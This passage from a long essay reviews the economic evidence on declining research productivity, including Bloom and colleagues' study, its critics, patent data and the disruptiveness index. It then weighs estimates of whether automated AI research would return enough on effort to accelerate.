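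MacAskill and Moorhouse give cognitive work a weight of 0.7 in research effort. With that weight, if thinking increases while equipment stays fixed, r falls to 0.7 of its former value, or about 3.6 for chips and 0.24 for the economy. Chips would stay above the threshold unless the weight were below about 0.2. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse's own calculation, this estimate assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment.

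### Whether exponential growth is the right benchmark

One objection to the study's measure of progress is that nobody should have expected a constant number of researchers to produce constant percentage growth. DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, accepted that ideas were getting harder to find by this measure, but asked, "why should that be the benchmark?" Bloom and colleagues partly agree, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

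Whether research productivity is falling can depend on whether growth is measured in percentages or in absolute amounts. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a critical essay from 2021, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues imagine a constant number of wheat researchers working from 1970 to 2010. Yields start at 100 bushels an acre, and their annual growth slows gradually from 3 percent to 2 percent. Research productivity falls by a third if growth is measured in percentages but rises by 80 percent if it is measured in bushels, because 2 percent of the 2010 yield is 5.4 bushels, compared with 3 bushels at the start.

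Both descriptions are correct because they compare β with different thresholds. A constant workforce produces constant percentage growth when β is zero and adds the same absolute amount each year when β is 1. Bloom and colleagues test whether β is above zero, but if an idea is thought of as a fixed addition, the relevant test is whether β is above 1. In the wheat example β is about 0.4, so research gets harder by the first standard and easier by the second.

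Chips are an extreme case of this. Guzey and colleagues calculate that if each idea added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. For the whole economy, research productivity fell under either benchmark, though by different amounts. At 1.5 percent a year, TFP roughly tripled over the period of the study, so one percent of growth added about three times as much in absolute terms at the end as at the start. After allowing for this and for slower growth, the absolute gain per researcher still fell about 13-fold.

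The absolute measure is more useful for judging whether automated research would accelerate. If λ is 1, the condition for acceleration is that β is below 1, which is also the condition for each researcher's absolute contribution to keep rising. Chips meet this condition, but the economy does not.

The economist Thomas Philippon objects more radically to the exponential benchmark. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he finds that total factor productivity grows by about the same amount each year, rather than the same percentage, in many countries and periods. The yearly amount has changed only occasionally, in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. On this account, the recent slowdown in percentage growth is expected, because a constant amount is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. More recently, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon report in *Is Growth Additive?* that American data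 favour the additive model even when the analysis starts out strongly weighted against it, and that professional forecasts and data from other countries fit it too.

Not everyone accepts that growth is linear. A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper* cites a critique that found that exponential growth fits the longer record better in a fair comparison, and that the straight-line fit to recent data mostly reflects assumptions about random errors. The economist David Weil isn't entirely convinced that growth can only be linear either. In the newspaper column *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, he explains that if one invention makes people 5 percent more productive and the next does the same, the gains compound.

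The occasional breaks are also a problem for the additive model, because they are what makes growth speed up over centuries. Philippon suggests that they arrive at random, with a chance of roughly 0.5 to 1 percent a year. *Is growth linear not exponential* finds this explanation unsatisfying. Long-run growth has been faster than linear, and probably faster than exponential, so if the additive model is right, the breaks should have become larger over time. For AI, the breaks matter more than the periods of linear growth between them. Philippon told the same columnist that the changes around 1930 were like shifting up two gears, and that the question is whether AI will be the next gear.

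Even if growth is additive, research may still be getting less productive. If a country adds the same amount to its technology every year but keeps hiring more researchers, each of them contributes less. Philippon concedes that his model does not necessarily solve the puzzle Bloom and colleagues found, in a passage quoted by the blogger himaginary (2022). His evidence is about how productivity grows over time, whereas the puzzle is about how much research it takes to sustain that growth.

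### Criticisms of the case studies

Guzey and colleagues also accuse the study of changing its definition of an idea from one case to the next. It measures progress in chips and crops by percentage growth, but progress in medicine by years of life gained, because life expectancy has risen by a steady number of years per decade. Yet crop yields have also risen in a straight line. If researchers always choose the measure that makes progress look steady, measured research productivity has to fall whenever effort rises, whatever the actual pace of progress. For cancer, Guzey and colleagues claim that treating life expectancy as the logarithm of the number of ideas would turn the decline in research productivity into a 1.2-fold rise. They think this is reasonable because the risk of death climbs steeply with age, so each extra year of life should be harder to gain.

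Bloom and colleagues replied in 2021 that they study exponential growth because ideas have no natural unit. They argued that if research effort has to grow exponentially to produce even linear progress, exponential progress must be harder still. This is a good answer about growth, but it does not justify the claim that ideas themselves are harder to find, because the study never counts ideas directly. For crops, the choice of unit makes little difference to the broad result, since a doubling of yields offsets only a small part of a 23-fold rise in research effort on corn.

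The chip estimate depends on how one counts researchers. Guzey and colleagues give a deliberately speculative calculation that makes the increase disappear:

| Adjustment | Remaining rise in effort |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 18-fold |
| Leave out research unrelated to semiconductors | 8-fold |
| Assume half the rest concerns other uses, such as solar cells and sensors | 4-fold |
| Assume the typical researcher has become a quarter as productive, because the best people went into software | None |
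| Assume older, more bureaucratic firms make research twice as hard | A fall of half |

Bloom and colleagues had already made the first adjustment. The second is a guess. On the third, Bloom and colleagues argue that dividing by wages allows for a loss of talent, because less able researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues answer that pay varies much less than ability. Steve Wozniak, who went on to co-found Apple, earned about $25,000 a year as an engineer in 1976, only 1.22 times the average for male graduates. The fourth adjustment offers a cause of the decline rather than a reason to doubt it, because a firm that needs twice as many researchers to get an idea into production really has become less productive.

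Guzey and colleagues think their own result, that the research needed to double chip density stayed constant, is extremely unlikely to be true, and Bloom and colleagues also questioned it in their reply. The exercise still shows that the 18-fold figure could be several times too high, but in that case r for chips is even larger. If effort rose only fourfold, chip research grew by about 3.2 percent a year, and r is about 11.

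A deeper objection to all the case studies is that progress often comes from new fields. A study of vacuum tubes would have found research getting harder, but it could not have predicted the transistor. Guzey and colleagues quote Bloom as saying that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to compensate. The case studies rule out the argument that research stays equally productive within each product. To account for new fields, the study has to rely on figures for the whole economy, which depend on TFP.

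### What productivity statistics miss

TFP is a poor measure of innovation over short periods. Guzey and colleagues point out that American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 percent and life expectancy by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its output per person had doubled. TFP can fall without any loss of technical knowledge because it also reflects recessions, regulation and how well an economy matches workers and capital to firms.

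Official statistics also leave out much of what people get for free. When Wikipedia replaced printed encyclopedias, their sales disappeared from the national accounts, and Wikipedia added almost nothing in their place. Guzey and colleagues ask readers who earn $200,000 a year whether they would rather give up the internet or half their salary. For anyone who would choose the pay cut, the internet is worth at least $100,000 a year, and the statistics record a small fraction of that.

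But mismeasurement on this scale can't account for the whole decline in research productivity. For productivity to have stayed constant, true growth would have had to rise 23-fold, as research effort did, for example from 1 percent a year in the 1930s to 23 percent by the 2000s. The share of growth that statisticians miss would have to rise enormously, because adding the same missed benefit to every decade raises progress at the start as well as at the end.

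The value of r is more vulnerable, since it depends on the total amount of missing progress. True growth would have to average 4.3 percent a year instead of 1.5 to bring r for the economy up to 1. Someone who would give up half their salary for the internet has in effect seen their income double over 30 years, or grow about 2.3 percent a year, which would cover most of the difference. But few people probably value the internet that highly, and the gap would have to persist for 75 years. Some of the missing value, such as free entertainment, also makes people better off without speeding up research, though better search engines and cheaper computing do help researchers.

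### Harder to find ideas, or harder to turn them into growth

The most direct recent challenge to Bloom and colleagues separates two steps that they treat as one. Research produces ideas, and ideas produce growth. If growth per researcher falls, either step could be responsible. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) use confidential Census Bureau records to follow American firms from 1977 to 2021, with patents as their measure of ideas. They found, as they had in the paper's first version from 2025, that researchers were becoming more productive at patenting.

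In Fort and colleagues' data, research spending rose almost threefold after inflation while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly level, the same puzzle that Bloom and colleagues start from. Yet patents per dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. They fell among firms listed on the stock market, which Bloom and colleagues relied on for their firm-level results. Fort and colleagues show that listed firms' share of American patents dropped from 63 to 55 percent. Manufacturers, which researchers have studied most, accounted for 73 percent of breakthrough patents in the 1970s but only 12 percent in the 2010s.

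Patents differ greatly in value, so a rising count could mean that firms are patenting more trivial inventions. Fort and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis using citations from other firms and breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures were higher per dollar of research at the end of the period than at the start, although breakthroughs surged during the internet boom and then fell back.

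They also estimate that in the late 1970s, a firm that increased its own accumulated research spending by 10 percent received about 2.5 percent more patents, and that by the 2010s it received about 4.6 percent more. This is a correlation within firms, so some other factor could have raised both research spending and patenting. But to explain the trend, that factor would need to have had a growing influence over time.

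The second step also appears intact. Firms whose stock of patents grows faster tend to have faster growth in sales per worker, and Fort and colleagues find that this link has not weakened. But the growth that remains after they account for patents has declined, especially since 2002. Something common to all firms is holding growth back, and it can't be identified from the data.

These results conflict with the original study less than the paper's title suggests. If each patent counts as one idea and researchers do not duplicate each other's work, a rise in patents per researcher shows that β is below 1, but not that it is zero. In Romer's original model, where β is zero, patents per researcher would have to rise as fast as the stock of knowledge. The dispute is therefore again partly about the benchmark, this time for patents rather than bushels.

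The steady link between patents and growth has a similar limitation. A firm with 100 patents needs one more to increase its total by 1 percent, while a firm with 1,000 needs ten, so the link could stay equally strong even if each additional patent contributed less and less to growth.

Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may now gain less from one another's ideas. If so, research could be as productive as ever for the firm that pays for it while producing less growth for the economy. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) find a similar pattern in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, which uses Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. They find that a dollar of research adds much more to a firm's output than it used to, but that rivals' research has also become more effective, so each innovation becomes obsolete sooner. A firm can therefore find plenty of new ideas and still grow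 slowly, because it has to replace its advantages more often.

The two explanations have different consequences for AI. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* observes that, if Bloom and colleagues are right, the obvious remedy for slow growth is to add more researchers, and AI could supply them. If the problem lies in turning ideas into growth, a vast AI workforce might invent a great deal without speeding up growth much. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. On this view, the prospects for invention are better than the growth figures imply, but inventions can be expected to do less for the economy.

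### Data that could settle the dispute

A useful first step would be a census of the people working on a technology, with some measure of their ability from before they entered the field and a separate record of their equipment. This would show whether the 18-fold rise in chip research was a rise in talent or only in spending. If progress closely followed the number of able researchers even when their equipment budgets did not grow, AI researchers would probably speed it up a great deal.

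Researchers would also need to separate R&D spending on improving existing products from spending on inventing new kinds. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research on new kinds of product could be as productive as ever if all the additional researchers had gone into improving existing ones. They think this unlikely, because a growing population should send more people into both. Records showing that spending on new kinds of product had grown, with no increase in the number or value of the new kinds created, would rule out the possibility that this research is as productive as ever.

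Economists could test the mismeasurement explanation by asking people how much money they would accept to give up various goods, as some already do for free online services. They would have to include older inventions, such as antibiotics and refrigerators, as well as the internet. If the value missing from the statistics were similar for inventions of every period, the fall in research productivity would be real. If recent inventions had far more missing value, the fall would be smaller than Bloom and colleagues estimate, and r for the economy would be higher.

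Finally, economists could trace how much each patent helps firms other than its owner grow. If that benefit has shrunk, ideas now contribute less to technology as a whole, and adding researchers of any kind would bring the same diminishing returns. If the benefit has held steady while growth has fallen as much in firms that make little use of new patents as in other firms, the cause probably lies outside research.

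## Why research productivity might fall, and whether AI would face the same causes

Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research productivity fell about 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Forecasters who apply that record to AI assume that the causes of the fall will continue when machines do the research. Some of the proposed causes are features of the problems being researched, so they would apply to AI too. But AI might avoid the causes that come from human researchers, who take decades to educate and differ in ability.

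### Easy discoveries first

The simplest explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first and leave the hard ones to their successors. Economists call this "fishing out", because fish get harder to catch as fewer remain in the lake.

Suppose chemists test compounds in random order and keep the best one so far. The tenth compound has a one in ten chance of beating all the earlier ones, and the thousandth has a one in a thousand chance. On average, the first 100 tests produce about five new bests, counting the first compound, and the next 9,900 produce fewer than five more.

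A million copies of an AI that tested compounds at random would face the same odds. *Scientific stagnation*, an essay on the shrinking returns to science, describes a possible stalemate in which computing power grows exponentially but the remaining problems get harder at the same pace, so the status quo continues indefinitely. The essay calls this one of the most plausible reasons a technological singularity might never happen.

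But how easy a discovery is depends on who is looking for it. Benjamin Jones cites GNoME, an AI tool for discovering materials, as an early sign that machines can identify combinations that are hard or costly for people to find. An AI that could reject most of the hopeless compounds without testing them would have a new supply of easy discoveries, at least for a while.

New topics can also replace exhausted ones. In economics, a new topic typically catches up with the output of older topics and later falls behind the field's average. The field still keeps publishing more because new topics keep appearing.

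Nobody can count the discoveries that remain, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in research productivity comes from fishing out. Economists mostly infer fishing out from the fall itself, so it is important to know how much of the fall the other causes explain.

### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Benjamin Jones (2008) points out that researchers have to learn what is already known before they can add to it, and that this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. They can study for longer, which leaves less time for inventing, or they can learn a narrower subject and rely on colleagues for the rest. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who was perhaps the only person in the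 world who did.

Jones looked for both responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999. He found the ages of about 56,000 inventors by matching their names and postcodes to a public website of birth dates. Over the period, the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and teams grew in all 36 technological categories. The average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Jones counted only people whose first patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, which probably understates the rise. Inventors who worked alone also became more specialised. Their chance of switching fields between one patent and the next fell by about 6 percent per decade.

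Jones then compared fields by the depth of their knowledge. He measured depth by counting the patents that a patent cites, the patents that those cite, and so on. Inventors in deeper fields worked in larger teams and switched fields less often, but they were hardly any older when they started. In 31 of the 36 categories, the average age at first patent was about 29. Jones argues that people would avoid a field that demanded many more years of study for the same income, so inventors adapt to a deep field by learning a smaller part of it.

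These findings show how inventors adapted but not how much productivity they lost, which can be roughly estimated from team size. If a patent is worth as much as before but needs 35 percent more inventors, output per inventor falls by about 1.2 percent a year. The later start matters much less, because 0.66 years is only about 2 percent of a 30-year career. Research productivity across the economy fell by 5.1 percent a year, so the two changes together account for perhaps a quarter of the decline. The share could be higher if narrow specialists also have worse ideas, or lower if larger teams produce better patents.

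AI would escape most of this burden. Jones's argument is based on people being born knowing very little and being unable to transfer their knowledge directly to others, whereas every copy of an AI model starts with everything the model has learned. The model can also learn from far more of the literature than a person could read in a lifetime. In his 2025 paper on AI in research, Jones suggests that combining such wide-ranging knowledge may let AI overcome the creative limits of individual people. Some of the burden would remain, because much of what skilled researchers know is unwritten, and a model that has read two relevant papers may still fail to connect them.

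### Duplicated work

When more people work on a problem, more of them make the same discovery. The parameter λ stands for this effect in the idea production function, but there is little direct evidence of its size. In his model, Jones assumes that inventors in a crowded specialty each have fewer original ideas.

At λ = 0.75, the 23-fold rise in American research effort since the 1930s would have cut research productivity by a factor of 23^0.25, or about 2.2. Duplication would then explain only a small part of the 41-fold fall. It could matter more for AI, because an AI workforce could grow much faster. With 10,000 times as many researchers, each would be a tenth as productive.

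Human researchers often repeat one another's work because they are rivals, or because nobody published the failed experiments. Copies of one AI could avoid much of this by sharing their experiment logs, although their common biases would still lead them to the same ideas. Competing companies would also still keep their results from one another.

### A larger but less able workforce

The share of American workers employed in research has tripled since 1960. If the most able people were already researchers, the additional recruits were probably less able on average. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. In their 2026 appendix, they estimate a fall of 52.6 percent between 1960 and 2021.

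Ekerdt and Wu can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from earnings. Researchers who leave for other work earn less than those who stay, which suggests that people on the margins of the profession are less able than the average researcher. The spread of researchers' earnings has also widened, as one would expect if researchers now vary more in ability. In their model, the fall comes mainly from the expansion of college education. A smaller share of graduates work in research than before, but there are many more graduates, and the model implies that the additional ones are less able on average.

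Ekerdt and Wu also have some evidence that doesn't depend on earnings. Young Americans in two long-running surveys took an aptitude test. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more varied scores in the later survey than in the earlier one, while the scores of other workers did not change in this way. In patent records, inventors who started in the 2010s received roughly 40 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the later inventors may have had less experience, or that the burden of knowledge may have held them back.

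The average ability of researchers stops falling once the share of people in research stops rising, so Ekerdt and Wu call the decline a transitional effect. The decline should not count towards β, which is meant to measure how much harder it gets to find ideas. After removing it, they predict that income per person will grow 1.85 times as fast in the long run as standard estimates imply.

The correction also raises r, the returns to research effort. A 49 percent fall over 57 years is about 1.2 percent a year. If that reduces the growth of research effort in the American economy from 4.3 to 3.1 percent a year, r rises from 0.35 to about 0.48. Multiplying the original 0.35 by Ekerdt and Wu's factor of 1.85 instead gives about 0.65. Both values are below 1, the threshold for acceleration.

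AI would not have this problem, because the ten-millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. It would also avoid most of the burden of knowledge. Subtracting another 1.2 percent a year for the growth of teams leaves effort growing by 1.9 percent a year, which makes r about 0.8. This estimate is generous, because the two effects probably overlap and it applies a trend in team size from 1975 to 1999 to a much longer period. Still, it suggests that the usual figures for the economy could understate by a factor of about two what AI researchers would achieve, without any change in how hard the remaining problems are.

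### Funding rules and regulation

Rules can make research less productive even when ideas are as easy to find as ever. If a regulator requires twice as many patients in each drug trial, every approved drug costs more to develop, although chemists are no less inventive. Funding agencies can have a similar effect by demanding more paperwork or by preferring safe projects.

These explanations are plausible, but there is little evidence of how large the effects are. Mandatory retirement is one rule that researchers have studied. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* describes what happened after American universities could no longer make professors retire at 70. The scientific workforce aged faster, and as the average age in a team or field rose, the ideas it used aged more than proportionally. Young scientists came under pressure to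 adopt older ideas.

Even if AI systems do the research, the people who decide what they work on might still hold professorships for 40 years. A drug also has to pass the same trials whether a person or a machine designed it. But this cause would affect AI very unevenly. A company that uses AI to improve its own software doesn't need a grant and faces far fewer rules than a drug company. Governments can also change their rules, and they would have more reason to if AI systems were producing thousands of promising drugs.

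### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

Citations offer another way to study how research has changed. In *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021; final version in *Nature*, 2023), Park, Leahey and Funk analysed 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.5 million patents from 1976 to 2010 to see whether new work replaces earlier work or builds on it. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors should cite the paper and stop citing the work it relied on.

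Their measure, the CD index, counts the later papers that fall into three groups:

- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is then:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The CD index runs from −1, for work that purely consolidates earlier research, to 1, for work that completely displaces it. Park and colleagues count citations from the first five years after publication.

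Imagine a battery paper with three references. Over the next five years, five papers cite it but none of its references, two cite both it and one of its references, and three cite only its references. The index is (5 − 2) / (5 + 2 + 3) = 0.3, so the paper is mildly disruptive.

Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it superseded earlier models. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which used established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22. Both papers describe work that won a Nobel Prize, so a low score does not mean a paper is unimportant.

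The average disruptiveness score for papers fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010 in the social sciences, and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Patent scores followed the same pattern. In titles, verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to "improve" and "enhance". Yet the number of highly disruptive papers and patents published each year stayed nearly constant. The average fell because researchers published much more work that was less disruptive.

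A constant number of breakthroughs from a growing workforce still means fewer breakthroughs per researcher. Park and colleagues doubt that the cause is fishing out, the depletion of easy discoveries, because different fields would be unlikely to run out at similar rates. They think researchers are drawing on a narrower part of existing knowledge. Over time, authors have cited a less varied set of papers, more of their own work, and older work, and all three habits are correlated with lower disruption. If this narrowing is the cause, an AI that had read the whole literature might reverse the decline. But the causation could also run the other way, since a researcher working on a small improvement has less reason to read widely.

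### The dispute over missing references

A paper's score can be misleadingly high when the database has no record of its references. Suppose a clerk forgot to enter the battery paper's three references. No later paper would count as citing them, so B and R would both be zero. All seven papers that cite the battery paper would count towards F, and its score would rise from 0.3 to 7/7 = 1, the highest possible.

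Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that such errors produced the decline. Park and colleagues' main analysis included about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1, but a bug in the plotting software hid them from the charts of how scores were distributed. When Holst and colleagues removed these entries, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. In the data they could check, most entries with a score of 1 had no recorded references. But when they looked up the original documents for 100 such papers and 100 such patents, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. As record-keeping improved, fewer entries received a false score of 1, and the average fell.

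Macher, Rutzer and Weder attribute most of the reported decline for patents to a related problem in the data, which leave out citations to patents granted before 1976. A patent from 1980 therefore seems to have fewer predecessors than it really had.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk object that Holst and colleagues used a different database for papers, in which the share of entries without references is about three times as high as in their own. About a fifth of the entries they could check were not research. These included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which would not be expected to cite anything. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had looked up, 48 were also in the database that Park and colleagues used, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded.

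They also reran the analysis with their critics' adjustment for entries without references. The average score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly the gap between an ordinary paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. The average for patents fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010. However, the adjustment may not fully address Macher and colleagues' objection, because a patent can be missing only some of its references.

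It now looks fairly clear that papers have become less disruptive, but the size of the decline is uncertain. The adjusted fall of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the original drop in the physical sciences and about a sixth of the drop in the social sciences. The adjustment also allows for changes in citation habits, so missing references may not explain the whole difference. Park and colleagues say that nearly 100 studies have found declining disruptiveness, some without using citations, but they rely on an inventory they helped write, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). It includes a study of 25 million papers that used a text-based measure and found that unconventional work had become rarer. Park and colleagues also cite studies that found disruption rising in young or fast-changing fields, including AI. That would fit the idea that a field produces the most new directions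 while it is young, and it is a reason not to assume that AI research is already in the same condition as older sciences.

### How AI could narrow research

AI might also add new causes, such as narrowing the range of topics that scientists study. The blog post *Evidence that artificial intelligence is increasing the impact, but narrowing the scope* (2026) discusses a study in *Nature* by Qianyue Hao of Tsinghua University and co-authors on how AI tools of all kinds affect researchers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5 percent narrower.

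Part of the difference in output may come from who adopts AI, since ambitious researchers are probably quicker to try new tools. The narrowing is easier to explain as an effect of the tools themselves. AI works best where data is already plentiful, so scientists who use it have a reason to choose established subjects. James Evans, a co-author, blames incentives more than the design of the systems. A scientist whose career depends on publications will use a faster tool to publish more, even if the field would gain more from a risky new question.

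Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the same incentives in their 2025 essay "Could AI slow science?". They argue that the number of papers has grown enormously without a matching rise in progress, so a shortage of papers can't be what holds science back. They say that using AI to produce more papers is like adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the toll booth. The extra papers could even make matters worse by making important ideas harder to find. They also warn that accurate predictions can take the place of understanding. Astronomers who believed the sun went round the earth kept improving their predictions by adding circles to their model, and AI would have helped them add more.

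This argument is good for human scientists who use AI to write papers faster. It is less convincing for a workforce of AI researchers, which could read every new paper and would not need publications to get a job. But developers would have to decide what to reward when training those researchers, and the value of a new line of research may take decades to become clear. If they rewarded citations and benchmark scores because those are easy to count, they could reproduce on a much larger scale the habits that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise.

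## Whether AI research repays effort fast enough to accelerate

An automated AI workforce would keep speeding up its own research only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Other fields are little help in guessing r for AI, because r is about 0.35 for the American economy and about 5 for computer chips. Several groups have tried to estimate it from the history of AI software. Most of their central estimates are somewhat above 1, but the data are poor, and most of the estimates ignore the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

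### How researchers estimate r for software

As with chips, researchers estimate r by comparing how fast the technology has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For AI software, they usually measure improvement by the fall in computing power needed to reach a fixed result, such as a given score on an image recognition test.

Language models provide a simple example. According to figures collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing power needed to train one to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. That is 1.43 doublings of efficiency a year. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after the company released ChatGPT in late 2022, or 1.23 doublings a year. If OpenAI's growth is typical of research effort on language models:

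r = 1.43 / 1.23 ≈ 1.2

The two rates cover different periods, and OpenAI is only one company, so this is an illustration of the method and not a serious estimate. The result also depends heavily on which measure of progress goes into it. Forethought collected most of the rates in this table:

| Software | Period | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, training (OpenAI's estimate) | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
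| Image recognition, training (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2012–2022 | 9 months |
| Image recognition, running | 2012–2017 | 15 months |
| Translation, training | Shorter | 4–6 months |
| The board game Go, training | Shorter | 4 months |
| The video game Dota, training | Shorter | 25 days |
| Language models, training | 2012–2023 | 8 months |
| Language models, training to the level of GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | 9 months |
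| Open language models, running | 2024–2025 | 7 months |

The GPT-2 figure comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who report a 700-fold fall in the computing power needed to match that model. It agrees well with the longer record for language models. But OpenAI's and Epoch AI's estimates for image recognition, probably the most carefully studied field, differ by nearly a factor of two. If we measure effort by OpenAI's staff growth, a doubling time of 16 months would give an r of 0.6, and four months would give 2.4. The 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues use for language models would give about 2.2.

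Rates of improvement vary even more widely across algorithms in general. Forethought cites a study of many families of algorithms, most of them unrelated to AI. Close to half had hardly improved over several decades, about a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. If future AI systems use very different software from today's, the record for language models may be a poor guide to how fast that software will improve.

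### Estimates for chess, vision and language

The early estimates come from Epoch AI, where Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho set out the method in 2024. They measured a field's research effort by its number of researchers. Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error. For two older kinds of software, the estimates were 1.1 for linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate limited resources, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true.

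Computer chess had the lowest value, 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. It also had some of the best data, because the Elo ratings of chess programs record progress year by year, whereas most fields have only an average rate for a whole period. Chess programs are not much like language models, so the low value is weak evidence about AI research as a whole. But it is a reason not to assume that better data would confirm the higher estimates.

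In 2025, Forethought concluded from this evidence that r for AI software is probably above 1. Epoch's researchers then extended the method to language models. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of papers published in a field as a stand-in for research effort. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of unique authors.) They started from deliberately vague assumptions about λ and β and worked out which values would fit the growth in papers and in efficiency:

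| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Two of the three intervals include values below 1. The interval for language models, the field that matters most here, is only just above 1. Some fitted values of λ are also above 1, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either value alone.

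Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. Its central value for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

### Which way the errors run

The intervals allow for uncertainty within the method, but the measures of progress and effort could themselves be wrong.

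One error probably makes r look too high. Software and computing power grew together, so some of the gains researchers credit to better software may have been possible only because models were getting bigger. Chan and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It does much better than older designs in large training runs but only slightly better in small ones.

Gundlach and colleagues measured this effect in 2025 by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolating the differences to the largest models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. That leaves a factor of only about 2.6 over 11 years for changes that help equally at any scale. At that rate,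 r in the language model example would be about 0.1.

That value is probably too low for a company with a fixed stock of chips. It would still have enormous computing power and could keep finding improvements that work at that scale, but it would lose the extra benefit that old improvements bring each time models get bigger. Nobody knows how much of the historical growth came from that benefit, but without it r would be lower than estimates from the historical record.

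Another error makes r look too low. Most of the estimates understate progress because they leave out gains that come after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model for a particular role or giving it better tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single such innovation often improved performance in a particular area more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally about as much as a hundredfold increase.

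It is also hard to decide whose research to count. For example, language models use "residual connections", an idea that owes a lot to work on computer vision, but a count of papers about language leaves that work out. Ho and Whitfill suspect that research outside the leading companies has grown more slowly than research inside them, in which case including it would raise r. The number of research and engineering staff across the whole sector grows by about 23 percent a year. If research effort grew at that rate, r in the language model example would rise from 1.2 to 4.8. That estimate is too high if outsiders contribute little to the best models, and Ho and Whitfill point out that outside ideas may be less useful because nobody has tried them at the largest scale.

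Other problems could bias the estimates in either direction. The estimates use the efficiency of training models rather than of running them. The two have improved at similar rates in the table above, but the figure for running models comes from a small set of open models over less than two years. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software improves at a constant rate, though they think progress may have accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

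The estimates also simplify by treating a better AI system as a larger number of researchers. If researchers' ability matters more than their number, r should be higher. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

### Separating efficiency from capability

Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI addresses this last difficulty in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). He divides AI research into tasks and defines capability as the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. He defines efficiency as the amount of work that a given amount of computing power does on them.

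In his model, an explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do become a bottleneck. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks but never becomes cheaper to run, so the company has a fixed number of AI researchers and progress slows.

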